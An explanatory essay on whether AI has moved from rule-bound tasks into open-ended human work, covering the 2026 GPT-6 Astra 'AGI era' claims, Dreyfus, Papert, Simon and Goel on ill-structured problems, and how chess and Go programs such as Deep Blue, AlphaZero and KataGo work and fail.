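# Has AI crossed a barrier from rule-based tasks into open-ended human territory?

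## What it means to say AI has crossed a barrier

For most of its history, artificial intelligence (AI) did best on tasks with fixed rules and a clear score. Programs beat the world's best players at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, but could do little else. In the 2020s developers began to sell systems that draft contracts, write software and operate a computer from a loosely worded request. Many people describe this change as crossing a barrier from games and tests into open-ended work that only humans used to do. They don't all mean the same thing by this, and whether they are right depends largely on what they mean.

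### The claim of September 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a prominent version of the claim when it released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ in ways that matter to the claim. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

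His other remarks were more guarded than the slogan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as calling it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once expected. When reporters asked whether Astra was AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he did not declare AGI on the company's behalf, saying only, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

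Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. In April 2026 the two companies replaced that condition with fixed dates, according to a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Calling a system AGI therefore now commits OpenAI to very little. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, complains that AGI has become a marketing term, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used nearly the same phrase. Huxiu also reports that the company's leaders gave three different answers within about ten days when discussing whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Altman thought it was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, chief research officer Mark Chen put the company 80% of the way there, and Brockman thought AGI had arrived.

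Outside OpenAI, some people doubted that the claim had a definite meaning, and others doubted that it was true. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by, and that a high test score cannot by itself put a system in "a fundamentally different category of intelligence". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's claims, accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance. But he expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where someone can verify the answer. He labelled this forecast as very tentative, but it is a more useful objection than Johnson's because events could prove it wrong.

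### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Most of the numbers in this debate are benchmark scores.

Astra is a language model, a neural network (a program with a vast number of adjustable internal settings) that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a higher score. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traces his interest in the idea to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. As Brockman retells it, Turing saw that nobody could write down all the rules for responding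 to questions, and proposed a machine that learns from a teacher who rewards and punishes it. Such a machine doesn't need anyone to write the rules, but someone or something still has to score its behaviour.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a code editor. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) describes how Astra uses browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person would, so programmers don't have to build a special connection to each one. The model runs within a harness, the software that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can greatly affect performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. When people say that "the AI" can do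 something, they are often talking about a model together with its harness.

A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks and cannot transfer its skill to others, while a general system can take on many. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality is separate from how well a system performs, since pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

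A task is set in a closed world when every relevant fact, possible move and measure of success is fixed in advance, as in chess. In an open world, facts nobody listed may matter and the goal itself may need working out. Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI* that benchmarks often measure competence in closed worlds, whereas talk of AGI implies that a system can cope in an open one, with conflicting goals, partial information and unclear norms.

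The range of tasks a system can do is separate from whether it can work in an open world. A self-driving car is narrow because it has one job, but it works in an open world, where it may meet unexpected obstacles such as a mattress on the road. A model that passes written exams in fifty subjects has a broad range, but its exam results are not evidence that it can work outside a closed world.

### Four readings of the claim

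"AI has crossed a barrier" may mean only that AI does more kinds of task than it used to. Hardly anyone disputes that it does. Fletcher and Khan, who are generally sceptical of AGI claims, say that narrow superhuman performance is decades old, but that it is new for a single system to perform plausibly in such a wide range of contexts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes much further. He tells Musser that AGI arrived with language models, because the range of things people could ask of them became open-ended. But a system could take on many more closed tasks without taking on any that call for judgement.

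People who talk about AI entering "human territory" usually seem to mean that it now does a new kind of task, one that lacks something its earlier tasks always had, such as explicit rules or a mechanical way to tell right answers from wrong ones. On this reading, AI has crossed the barrier if it can reliably do even one such task.

Other people mean that AI now understands what it is doing, whereas earlier programs only followed rules or matched patterns. In principle, at least, whether a machine understands does not depend on the kind of task it does. One machine might understand chess, and another might write a moving condolence letter without understanding anything.

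A threshold is a point where something changes, so saying that AI has crossed one means more than saying it has moved further along a scale. The word "era" suggests a threshold, while Brockman's remark about bits and pieces sounds more like a scale. Some researchers define AGI itself by grades.

An example shows how these readings differ. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises that the model can create and host web apps and games directly from a prompt. Suppose a café owner asks for a table-booking app and gets one that works. Customers can book, the bookings appear on a screen by the till, and no table is double-booked.

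The app is further evidence that AI does more kinds of task, since the same model also formats legal contracts and fills in draft tax returns, which no chess program could do.

Whether the model has done a different kind of task depends on what the owner asked for. If the request came with a full specification and a set of automatic tests, the job was close to a closed world, and "working" meant passing the tests. If the owner just said "something for bookings", the model had to decide things nobody had mentioned, such as what to do about a party of twelve or whether regulars could keep their usual table. The finished code might be identical in both cases. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which the request was for a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a complete site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds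 to ask which industry the person was moving into. Noticing that an important fact is missing is an open-world skill, and the demonstration is some evidence that Astra has it. However, OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Astra does this.

We can infer almost nothing about understanding from the app. A system that grasped what a booking is for could have written it, but a system that recombined pieces of the many existing booking programs perhaps could have too. Telling them apart would require changing the problem so that familiar patterns no longer apply, or looking inside the model.

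A single working app cannot show whether AI has crossed a threshold, because earlier models wrote apps too. Suppose the share of requests that produce a usable app has risen steadily with each new model. Someone whose app crashed last year but runs this year may experience a sudden change, even though the overall improvement was gradual. A threshold in a stronger sense would require a sudden jump in that share, or a point at which people could start to do something quite different with the results, such as putting an app into use without anyone checking it.

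### What a barrier claim needs

Anyone who claims that AI has crossed a barrier has to define the barrier without reference to what machines can do today. If "human territory" means the tasks that machines cannot do, AI can never enter it, because each task leaves the territory once a machine can do it. If it means the tasks that machines could not do a few years ago, AI enters it all the time, and entered it with chess in 1997. Neither definition is informative about 2026. The claim needs a feature that would have sorted tasks in 1960 the same way it sorts them now, such as whether a task has written rules. Whether a task "takes real intelligence" does not qualify, since people tend to revise their view of what takes real intelligence once a machine has done it.

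The claim also needs a test that could come out negative. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim that people will look back on this period as the beginning of something, and says this makes it harder to falsify. It is hard to think of a result a laboratory could publish next month that would refute it.

OpenAI's charter gives a firmer definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and such work could at least in principle be counted. Johnson objects that somebody has to decide what is economically valuable, and Fletcher and Khan ask whether the comparison is with the best human, an average one or one picked at random. These are real problems about how to count, but people could settle them by stating a convention and sticking to it. OpenAI has built a benchmark of economically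 valuable work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials don't mention it, which is odd given that the company's president was talking about AGI.

ARC Prize, the foundation that makes ARC-AGI-3, put forward a barrier claim that could be proved wrong. Before the benchmark came out, its staff hypothesised that machines would continue to need more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game, and that this would remain a dividing line. When they tested this, Astra's results contradicted the hypothesis. The foundation still declines to call Astra AGI, partly because the benchmark's games have fixed mechanics and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

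People who doubt that AI has crossed a barrier also need a test for whether it has. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is very likely right, but almost any machine, however capable, would probably have some gap of this sort, so finding one is weak evidence that a barrier remains. A Huxiu commentary argues, less convincingly, that AGI cannot have arrived because people still disagree about whether it has. But it also lists four incompatible definitions of AGI, and people who use different definitions will keep disagreeing whatever machines can do.

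Five features of narrow tasks seem definite enough to use in comparing tasks. The task has written rules. A person or a mechanical procedure can check the answer. The worker's instructions state the goal. The setting is closed, so nothing unforeseen gets in and mistakes do not get out. Someone other than the worker has chosen the question. One can check whether a task has each feature without knowing whether any machine can do the task, and then see how well machines perform when that feature is missing. Understanding is not on the list because it is a property of whoever does the task, and it needs a separate argument.

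Chess has all five features, which is perhaps why it was the standard example of what machines are good at for so long. Most other work has only some of them. An open problem in mathematics comes with no method for solving it, but a computer can check a fully formalised proof line by line. The café owner can find out in a minute whether the booking app runs, but may need a month to find out whether it suits the café. AI could therefore no longer need one of these features and still depend heavily on another.

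## Two early accounts of the border: Dreyfus and Simon

Long before language models, people looked for features that separate the tasks machines can do from those they cannot. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. By 1964 neither looked close. That summer the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, employed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to study the prospects for thinking machines. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus argued that digital computers could do some kinds of intelligent activity and not others, however hard the programmers worked. In 1973 Simon argued that no real border of this sort exists.

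### Dreyfus's four areas

Dreyfus started from a pattern in AI's first decade, in which a quick success was followed by confident predictions and then very little progress. Programmers had a mechanical dictionary working by 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. Researchers tended to think of intelligence as a continuum, so they saw any early success as a step towards everything else. Critics later called this inference the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus thought the successes and failures belonged to different kinds of activity, which he sorted into four numbered areas. His later book put these areas in a different order.

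| Area | What marks it | Examples | Programs in 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context don't matter; people learn by repetition | The memory game "Geography", mazes solved by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Decision trees, searches through lists |
| II. Non-formal | Meaning and context matter but nobody has spelled them out; people learn from clear examples | Riddles, problems that need insight, translating a natural language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | None |
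| III. Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and don't depend on context; people learn by rule | Nim, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Exact procedures, or searches with a limit on their growth |
| IV. Complex formal | Formal in principle, but too large to calculate out in practice; people learn by rule and practice | Chess, Go, complicated planning puzzles, proofs in undecidable mathematics, finding complex patterns in noise | Searches that use rules of thumb to discard unpromising branches |

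(In "Geography", each player names a country that begins with the last letter of the previous one. In nim, players take matchsticks from rows. A branch of mathematics is decidable if some mechanical procedure can settle every statement in it.)

Dreyfus expected digital computers to do well in the associationistic and simple formal areas and to make only a little progress in the complex formal one. He called the non-formal area, which included "all our everyday activities in indeterminate situations", "totally intractable". He also thought the field was already close to its limit.

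This is a good claim about a barrier because unstated context is a feature of the activity, not of any machine, and because the forecast could prove wrong.

### Three arguments about what a machine can be told

Dreyfus assumed that a digital computer can work only with separate, unambiguous pieces of information, so somebody has to put a problem into that form before the computer can start. He gave three reasons why nobody could do this for everyday problems.

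Dreyfus's best-known example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, its past results and its jockey, and Dreyfus granted that a machine restricted to such facts might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner, and such a fact occasionally decides the race. Nobody can write a complete list of these facts. A machine would never finish examining everything that could matter, and if it left things out to save time, it would sometimes miss the deciding fact. Picking extra facts at random doesn't help either, because the machine would need a list to pick from. Chess does have such a list, since a finite set of concepts determines every possible position, so he saw the number of possibilities in chess as only a practical obstacle. He thought that people keep the unlisted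 facts on the fringes of consciousness.

In *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, Crease (2019) treats the bet as a case of the frame problem, or how a system can tell what is relevant without going through everything it knows. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought programmers could give the machine a "frame", a set of rules covering the factors in a given sort of situation. If unusual factors came up, they could add another frame for spotting them. Dreyfus replied that the machine would then need yet another frame to determine when to use the new one, and so on without end.

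Dreyfus next argued that before anyone can solve an ill-structured problem, somebody has to separate the essential facts from the inessential ones. If the programmer does this, the hard part is already done before the machine starts. If a planning program does it, that program needs its own way to tell what is essential, which calls for a higher-level program, and so on. Which facts are essential depends on the goal, and the goal depends on what the person needs, but people often begin with only a vague sense that something is wrong. Someone who dislikes their living room might move the sofa, repaint a wall, and realize only after taking down the curtains that they wanted more light. Dreyfus concluded that such needs become definite only while the person is solving the problem, so nobody can enter them beforehand as data.

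Dreyfus's last argument was about ambiguous words. In the sentence "The bank couldn't cope with the flood," the bank is probably the side of a river if the flood is water, and the flood is probably one of withdrawals if the bank is a business. A person can leave both words a little open and settle them together. Dreyfus argued that a computer has to make every word definite before it can make any word definite, so it goes round in a circle. He saw the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on things like whether one side can force a checkmate, and those depend in turn on which pieces are in danger.

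### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, where Dreyfus then taught, wrote a furious rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). A lot of it is abuse, but it also seriously weakens Dreyfus's arguments.

Papert replied to the racehorse example that people at the track don't know about the goldenrod either. Anyone without superhuman knowledge will sometimes do worse than somebody else, so an occasional miss cannot show that a machine falls short of ordinary human intelligence. Dreyfus had compared the machine with a bettor who overlooks nothing, a mistake Papert called the "superhuman human fallacy". This seems right to me as an answer to the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't address the interesting part of the example, that a person who does hear about the fight sees at once that it matters.

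Papert answered the circle of words and context with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. By Dreyfus's reasoning nobody could solve them, because each unknown depends on the other. Yet adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Programs routinely handle symbols whose values are still open, and programmers often define a thing partly in terms of itself, so "danger" in chess poses no special problem. Papert accused Dreyfus of an "unthinkable fallacy", declaring a procedure impossible because he couldn't think of one. The equations show that the circle is not a logical barrier, but they are much easier than language. They have exactly one solution, while the sentence about the bank has two sensible readings and nothing in it shows which is meant. Papert himself called ambiguity a serious practical problem. Neither reply addresses the case of the person who doesn't yet know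 what is wrong with the living room.

Papert also distinguished four kinds of barrier. A task may be impossible for any finite machine, nobody may yet know how to do it, it may cost too much, or too few capable people may be working on it. He thought the main obstacles to an intelligent robot were cost and a shortage of people, because intelligence takes a great deal of knowledge. He also thought Dreyfus had mistaken the failures of small, error-ridden programs for an absolute limit. Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

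Papert's most awkward charge was that Dreyfus's four areas depended more on the state of the art than they appeared to. He said Dreyfus tended to call an activity formal if a program for it existed, blaming any difficulty on its size, and non-formal if he knew of no program. The charge is unfair to some of the examples, such as riddles and translation, which plainly do depend on unstated context. It is fairer to the entries on pattern recognition, where Dreyfus classed reading a typed page as simple formal and recognising distorted patterns as non-formal.

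### How the forecasts turned out

Dreyfus was right about the simple formal area. Computers play nim perfectly, and in 2007 researchers completed a computer proof that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

Dreyfus did badly on the complex formal area, which includes chess, although not as badly as is often said. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, trace the story that he said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. He had actually reported, correctly, that one particular program lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. He lost to an MIT program in 1967, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next day Dreyfus said on television that he had always believed computers could in principle play chess at world-champion level.

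That defence is about half true. In 1965 Dreyfus did write that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But he also listed chess among the "uncomputable games" and wrote that attempts to refine a program's rules of thumb would eventually run into limits in principle, not just in practice. He considered calculating every line of play, finding a mathematical shortcut, and getting experts to state their know-how as rules. Martin and Williams suggest that he overlooked another option, a machine that uses records of what experts did without anyone stating the rules behind it. Deep Blue used 700,000 stored grandmaster games in this way.

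Dreyfus's forecast about the non-formal area matters most here, and it was wrong for several of his own examples. Language models translate natural languages and answer riddles, and machines now routinely recognise varied and distorted patterns. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, accept that machines handle some text and image tasks at a human level. They still think that Dreyfus has not been refuted, because a system may display ethical or moral reasoning without really engaging in it. But Dreyfus's table classified activities, and he forecast that digital computers would fail at some of them, which is a separate question from whether a machine that succeeds also understands.

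Dreyfus did not rule out progress in the non-formal area, but he wrote that it would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only prototype. Neural networks might seem to be such computers. Dreyfus quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's suggestion of a computer whose parts have no simple, easily described functions and which works with patterns and vague similarities. That is a fair description of a neural network. Neural networks also learn from examples, which is how Dreyfus said people learn non-formal activities.

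However, neural networks are programs that run on digital chips. Dreyfus looked forward to "non-digital automata" and said that a machine able to do the activities in Area II could not be a digital computer. He knew that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical information processor, including a brain, but he dismissed this as impractical because nobody knew the equations that describe the brain and solving them would take far too long. Neural networks avoid this difficulty because they don't reproduce the physics of the brain.

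Papert had already seen why digital hardware need not matter. He imagined a sealed computer sorting cubes into two stacks. An observer could find rough rules for the sorting but might never work out the exact criterion, because the program consists of instructions for moving data around and contains nothing like "if six edges are visible". A machine can follow exact rules for moving data without anyone having written rules about cubes, horses or sentences. Dreyfus's arguments are much stronger against the usual method of 1965, in which programmers wrote down the relevant facts and rules, than against digital computers as such.

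He did not use this defense when neural networks became popular, either. Schuering and Schmid note that he extended his criticism to them in 1992. Some later critics make a different objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, avoids the problem of explicit rules. It objects that such systems calculate relevance as closeness between numerical representations, while nothing matters to them. Even if that is so, the translation may be perfectly good, so the objection does not make the forecast correct.

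Others still claim that general AI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The usual reply is that brains are physical and physical systems are computable. This shows at most that general AI is possible in principle, which Dreyfus had conceded. Machine translation is a stronger reply, because engineers built good systems without first having an adequate mathematical model of how people translate.

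### Simon's six conditions

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) opens with a warning about categories defined only by what their members are not. One example is the UFO, something in the sky that known laws and objects don't explain. Investigators can shrink this category by explaining sightings, but they can hardly ever prove it empty, because they would have to explain every one. "Ill-structured problem" is the same kind of category if it just means a problem that is not well structured. So is "human territory" if it just means whatever machines have not yet done.

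So Simon asked what a well-structured problem would need. He collected six conditions, which a problem can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every situation it might reach or consider along the way. Simon calls this representation a problem space.
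3. The solver can represent the possible moves, including moves that it might consider but that turn out not to be allowed.
4. The solver can represent any knowledge it might gain about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and searching.

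Simon found that the fourth condition is a problem even for proving theorems in formal logic, where a proof checker supplies the test and there is no outside world to predict. A person stuck on a proof may step outside the formal language and reason about it, or borrow an idea from the proof of a different theorem. If the solver may use any idea that occurs to it, nobody can lay out the relevant knowledge in advance, but without that freedom it may never find the proof, because there are so many possible steps. Simon observed that what people call ingenuity generally involves breaking this condition.

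In chess, a best move exists in principle, but no player can calculate it, so a program has to use an approximate score in place of the real test. It also has to predict the opponent's replies, and its predictions may be wrong. Each reply changes the problem, and a player cannot take back a bad move. Simon concluded that choosing a single move may be a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is not.

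Simon says that chess, then the standard example of a task with everything fixed in advance, fits that description only for an imaginary player with unlimited computing power. For any real player, he writes, it's hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a problem solver.

### Designing a house and cooking a dinner

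Simon then took a problem that nearly everyone would call ill-structured, designing a house. At the start, the architect has no definite test of success. Nobody could list all the structures and materials an architect might consider, which for Simon include ice and camel hides. Drawings and models also don't fully predict how the finished building will turn out, as with Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which often leaked.

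Architects cope by breaking the job up. The task brings to mind a list of things to settle, such as the site, the number of storeys and the type of frame. Thinking about the structure leads to the utilities, and then to the heating, until the architect has a fairly definite problem to solve, such as how to keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Simon proposed that a machine could work in the same way, with one part solving the current small problem while another detected features of the situation and retrieved new requirements from a large memory. With this method, a later decision can undo an earlier one, and some requirements may never come to mind. But human architects have these troubles too, and Simon saw no reason to think that machines would need any fundamentally new mechanism.

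Cooking dinner for six friends illustrates the six conditions. There is no mechanical test of a good dinner, though there is one for whether the food was ready by eight. Nobody can list every possible dinner, because the host might order in or move the meal to the park. The possible moves are open-ended too, since a plan built around one small oven doesn't include borrowing the neighbour's. The day before, the host hears that two of the guests have just separated, which matters for the seating, but a plan made of recipes and cooking times can't represent it. The oven runs hot, so the plan is wrong about when a forty-minute dish will be done. And asking every guest about every dish would take longer than the host has.

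The dinner fails all six conditions. But once the host has settled the menu, the guest list and the time, working out when each dish should go into the oven comes close to meeting them, and a simple scheduling program could do it. Saying that a computer had planned the dinner party would leave out most of the planning, which the host did. To judge any report that a machine has done an open-ended task, readers need to know how much of the task people had formalised before the machine started.

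Simon answered some critics who said that the real problem solving happens when a person gives a problem its structure, and that the machine only finishes the job. He replied that if this were true, only the first puzzle of a given kind would be hard, since the structure would carry over to the rest. His reply shows that solving a structured problem can still be real work, but not that a machine can supply the structure, and Simon agreed that much of the effort goes into supplying it.

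### Goel's objection

The cognitive scientist Vinod Goel thought Simon had overlooked a real difference. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, compared recordings of people thinking aloud. Professional designers spent two to three hours on tasks such as designing an automated post office. Students worked on a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD plus GERALD equals ROBERT. Explicit deductions produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle sessions and only 1.3% in the design sessions. The designers also decided for themselves when they were finished, and sometimes tried to change the client's request to suit what they already knew how to do.

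Goel traced the difference between puzzles and design to the kind of rule involved. The rules of a game or puzzle define it, so someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. Most constraints on a design, however, are negotiable. An architect who is asked for a new house and persuades the client to renovate the old one is still doing design. This distinction is sharper than the one between well-structured and ill-structured problems, which defines design only by what it lacks.

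But the evidence for it is thin. The detailed results come from three expert designers and two undergraduate puzzle solvers, so expertise may explain part of the gap. Goel also concedes a good deal to Simon. He says the two kinds of problem solving are hard to tell apart step by step, and that the differences appear only in a more abstract description.

In *Creative brains*, Goel (2014) later described an architect with damage to the right frontal part of the brain whose IQ and memory were still excellent. Asked to redesign a laboratory, the patient produced three unrelated fragments and could not develop them, while a healthy architect turned one early idea, step by step, into a finished plan. Goel concluded that design needs two mechanisms, one for precise reasoning and another for vague, half-formed ideas. A single patient cannot establish that, but the case suggests that a person can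 lose much of the ability to make an indefinite problem definite while keeping the ability to solve definite ones.

The weakest part of Simon's proposed machine is the one that must recognise when something in memory has become relevant. Dreyfus said no digital computer could do this for a horse race. Simon assumed that this part would work, and he set aside perception and most of the difficulties of understanding language as outside his subject. Goel guessed that the missing mechanism might resemble "subsymbolic" models, the family that includes neural networks. Such models have since got much further with language than the kind Simon had in mind. Simon was therefore too optimistic about the tools AI already had in 1973, even if he was right that the border is a matter of degree.

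## Getting past written rules in games and in language

In a game such as chess, the rulebook defines the legal moves and the result. For decades, programmers also wrote down players' know-how, such as when a rook is worth more than usual. Machines first stopped needing this written know-how in games, where the rulebook still applied. Conversation has no rulebook, since nobody has written down what makes a reply good.

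### Searching a tree of moves

For most of the twentieth century, chess programs chose their moves by minimax search. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score if both players choose what is best for them. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White. The positions after A score +3 and +5, and those after B score −2 and +9. Black will choose the lower score each time, so A is worth +3 to White and B is worth −2. White plays A, even though the highest-scoring position comes after B, because Black would not allow that position.

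The program can often skip part of this work. Once it has calculated that A is worth +3 and that one reply to B leads to −2, it doesn't need to look at Black's other reply, because B can't be better than A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program look much further ahead in the same time. But no computer can search a whole game of chess to the end, so how well it plays depends heavily on the numbers at the tips of the tree.

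Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, calculated those numbers by adding up the values of about 8,000 patterns that its chips could recognise. Engineers set most of the values by hand. For example, the value of a rook depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the same file (column of squares), whether a well-guarded knight or bishop blocked the way, and how close the file was to the centre. A rook behind one of its own pawns normally got little credit, but if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value of an open file. This exception proved critical in the second game of the match. Grandmasters also put together an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand.

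None of this work was useful outside chess, and the same approach failed at Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, avoided this problem with AlphaGo, which learned from records of human games and in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself.

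### How AlphaZero learned

DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero, which has a neural network where Deep Blue had its table of patterns. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the final result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). It starts with random settings, so its output is worthless at first.

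To choose a move during training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path down the tree of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network makes a forecast for that position, and the program adds the forecast to a running average for every move along the path. At each step on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest value of

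$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the position and $a$ is a possible move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average forecast from the simulations that have tried $a$, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave to $a$ before any simulation tried it. $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried $a$, and the sum adds these counts over every move $b$ available in the position. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

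Suppose there are only two moves, $c$ is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried the first move 80 times, with an average forecast of 0.30 and an initial probability of 0.6. Its total is 0.30 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.37. The search has tried the second move 20 times, with an average forecast of 0.20 and an initial probability of 0.4, so its total is 0.20 + 0.4 × 10/21, or about 0.39. The next simulation tries the second move, even though the first has a higher average forecast. If the second move keeps giving mediocre results, its bonus shrinks and the search goes back to the first.

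When the simulations are over, AlphaZero picks a move at random, with the moves it tried most often being the most likely. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the actual result, $v$ is the network's forecast, $p_a$ is the probability the network gave to move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share of simulations that tried it. (The full formula has another term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large.) The first part is small when the forecast was right. The second part is smallest when the network's first guess matches the outcome of the search. A search usually finds better moves than a first guess does, so the network learns to guess what a search would have found, and the next search then starts from better guesses.

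AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours by playing 44 million practice games, without any strategy supplied by programmers or grandmasters. During training it rediscovered the most popular human openings. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program that evaluated positions using rules written by people, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

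However, AlphaZero's designers still had to supply a good deal:

- **The legal moves.** AlphaZero had the complete rules, and the designers matched the network's inputs and outputs to the board and the pieces.
- **A perfect simulator.** The search could try out any move and get exactly the position that would follow in a real game.
- **A final score.** Every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and nobody had to judge which.
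- **Almost unlimited practice.** Thousands of specialised chips played games around the clock, and a lost game cost nothing but electricity.

The host of the dinner for six has none of these, and cannot try out 800 seating plans on the same guests. DeepMind's later program MuZero, published in 2020, partly removed one requirement by learning its own model of what each move leads to, so its search no longer needed the simulator. But it still practised on games that had a score.

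AlphaZero's skill also did not transfer. Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for all three games but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each. The chess network has outputs for 4,672 moves and the shogi network for 11,259. The shogi moves include putting a captured piece back on the board, which the chess network has no output for because chess doesn't allow it. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. That fairly describes the learning method, but each trained copy was a narrow system, like Deep Blue.

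### The attacks on Go programs

Programs of this kind have weaknesses even within their own game. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to find its likely responses.

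The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human level. When the team let KataGo examine ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. To win, it lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and that estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

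A strong Go player on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer. The player beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. The player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

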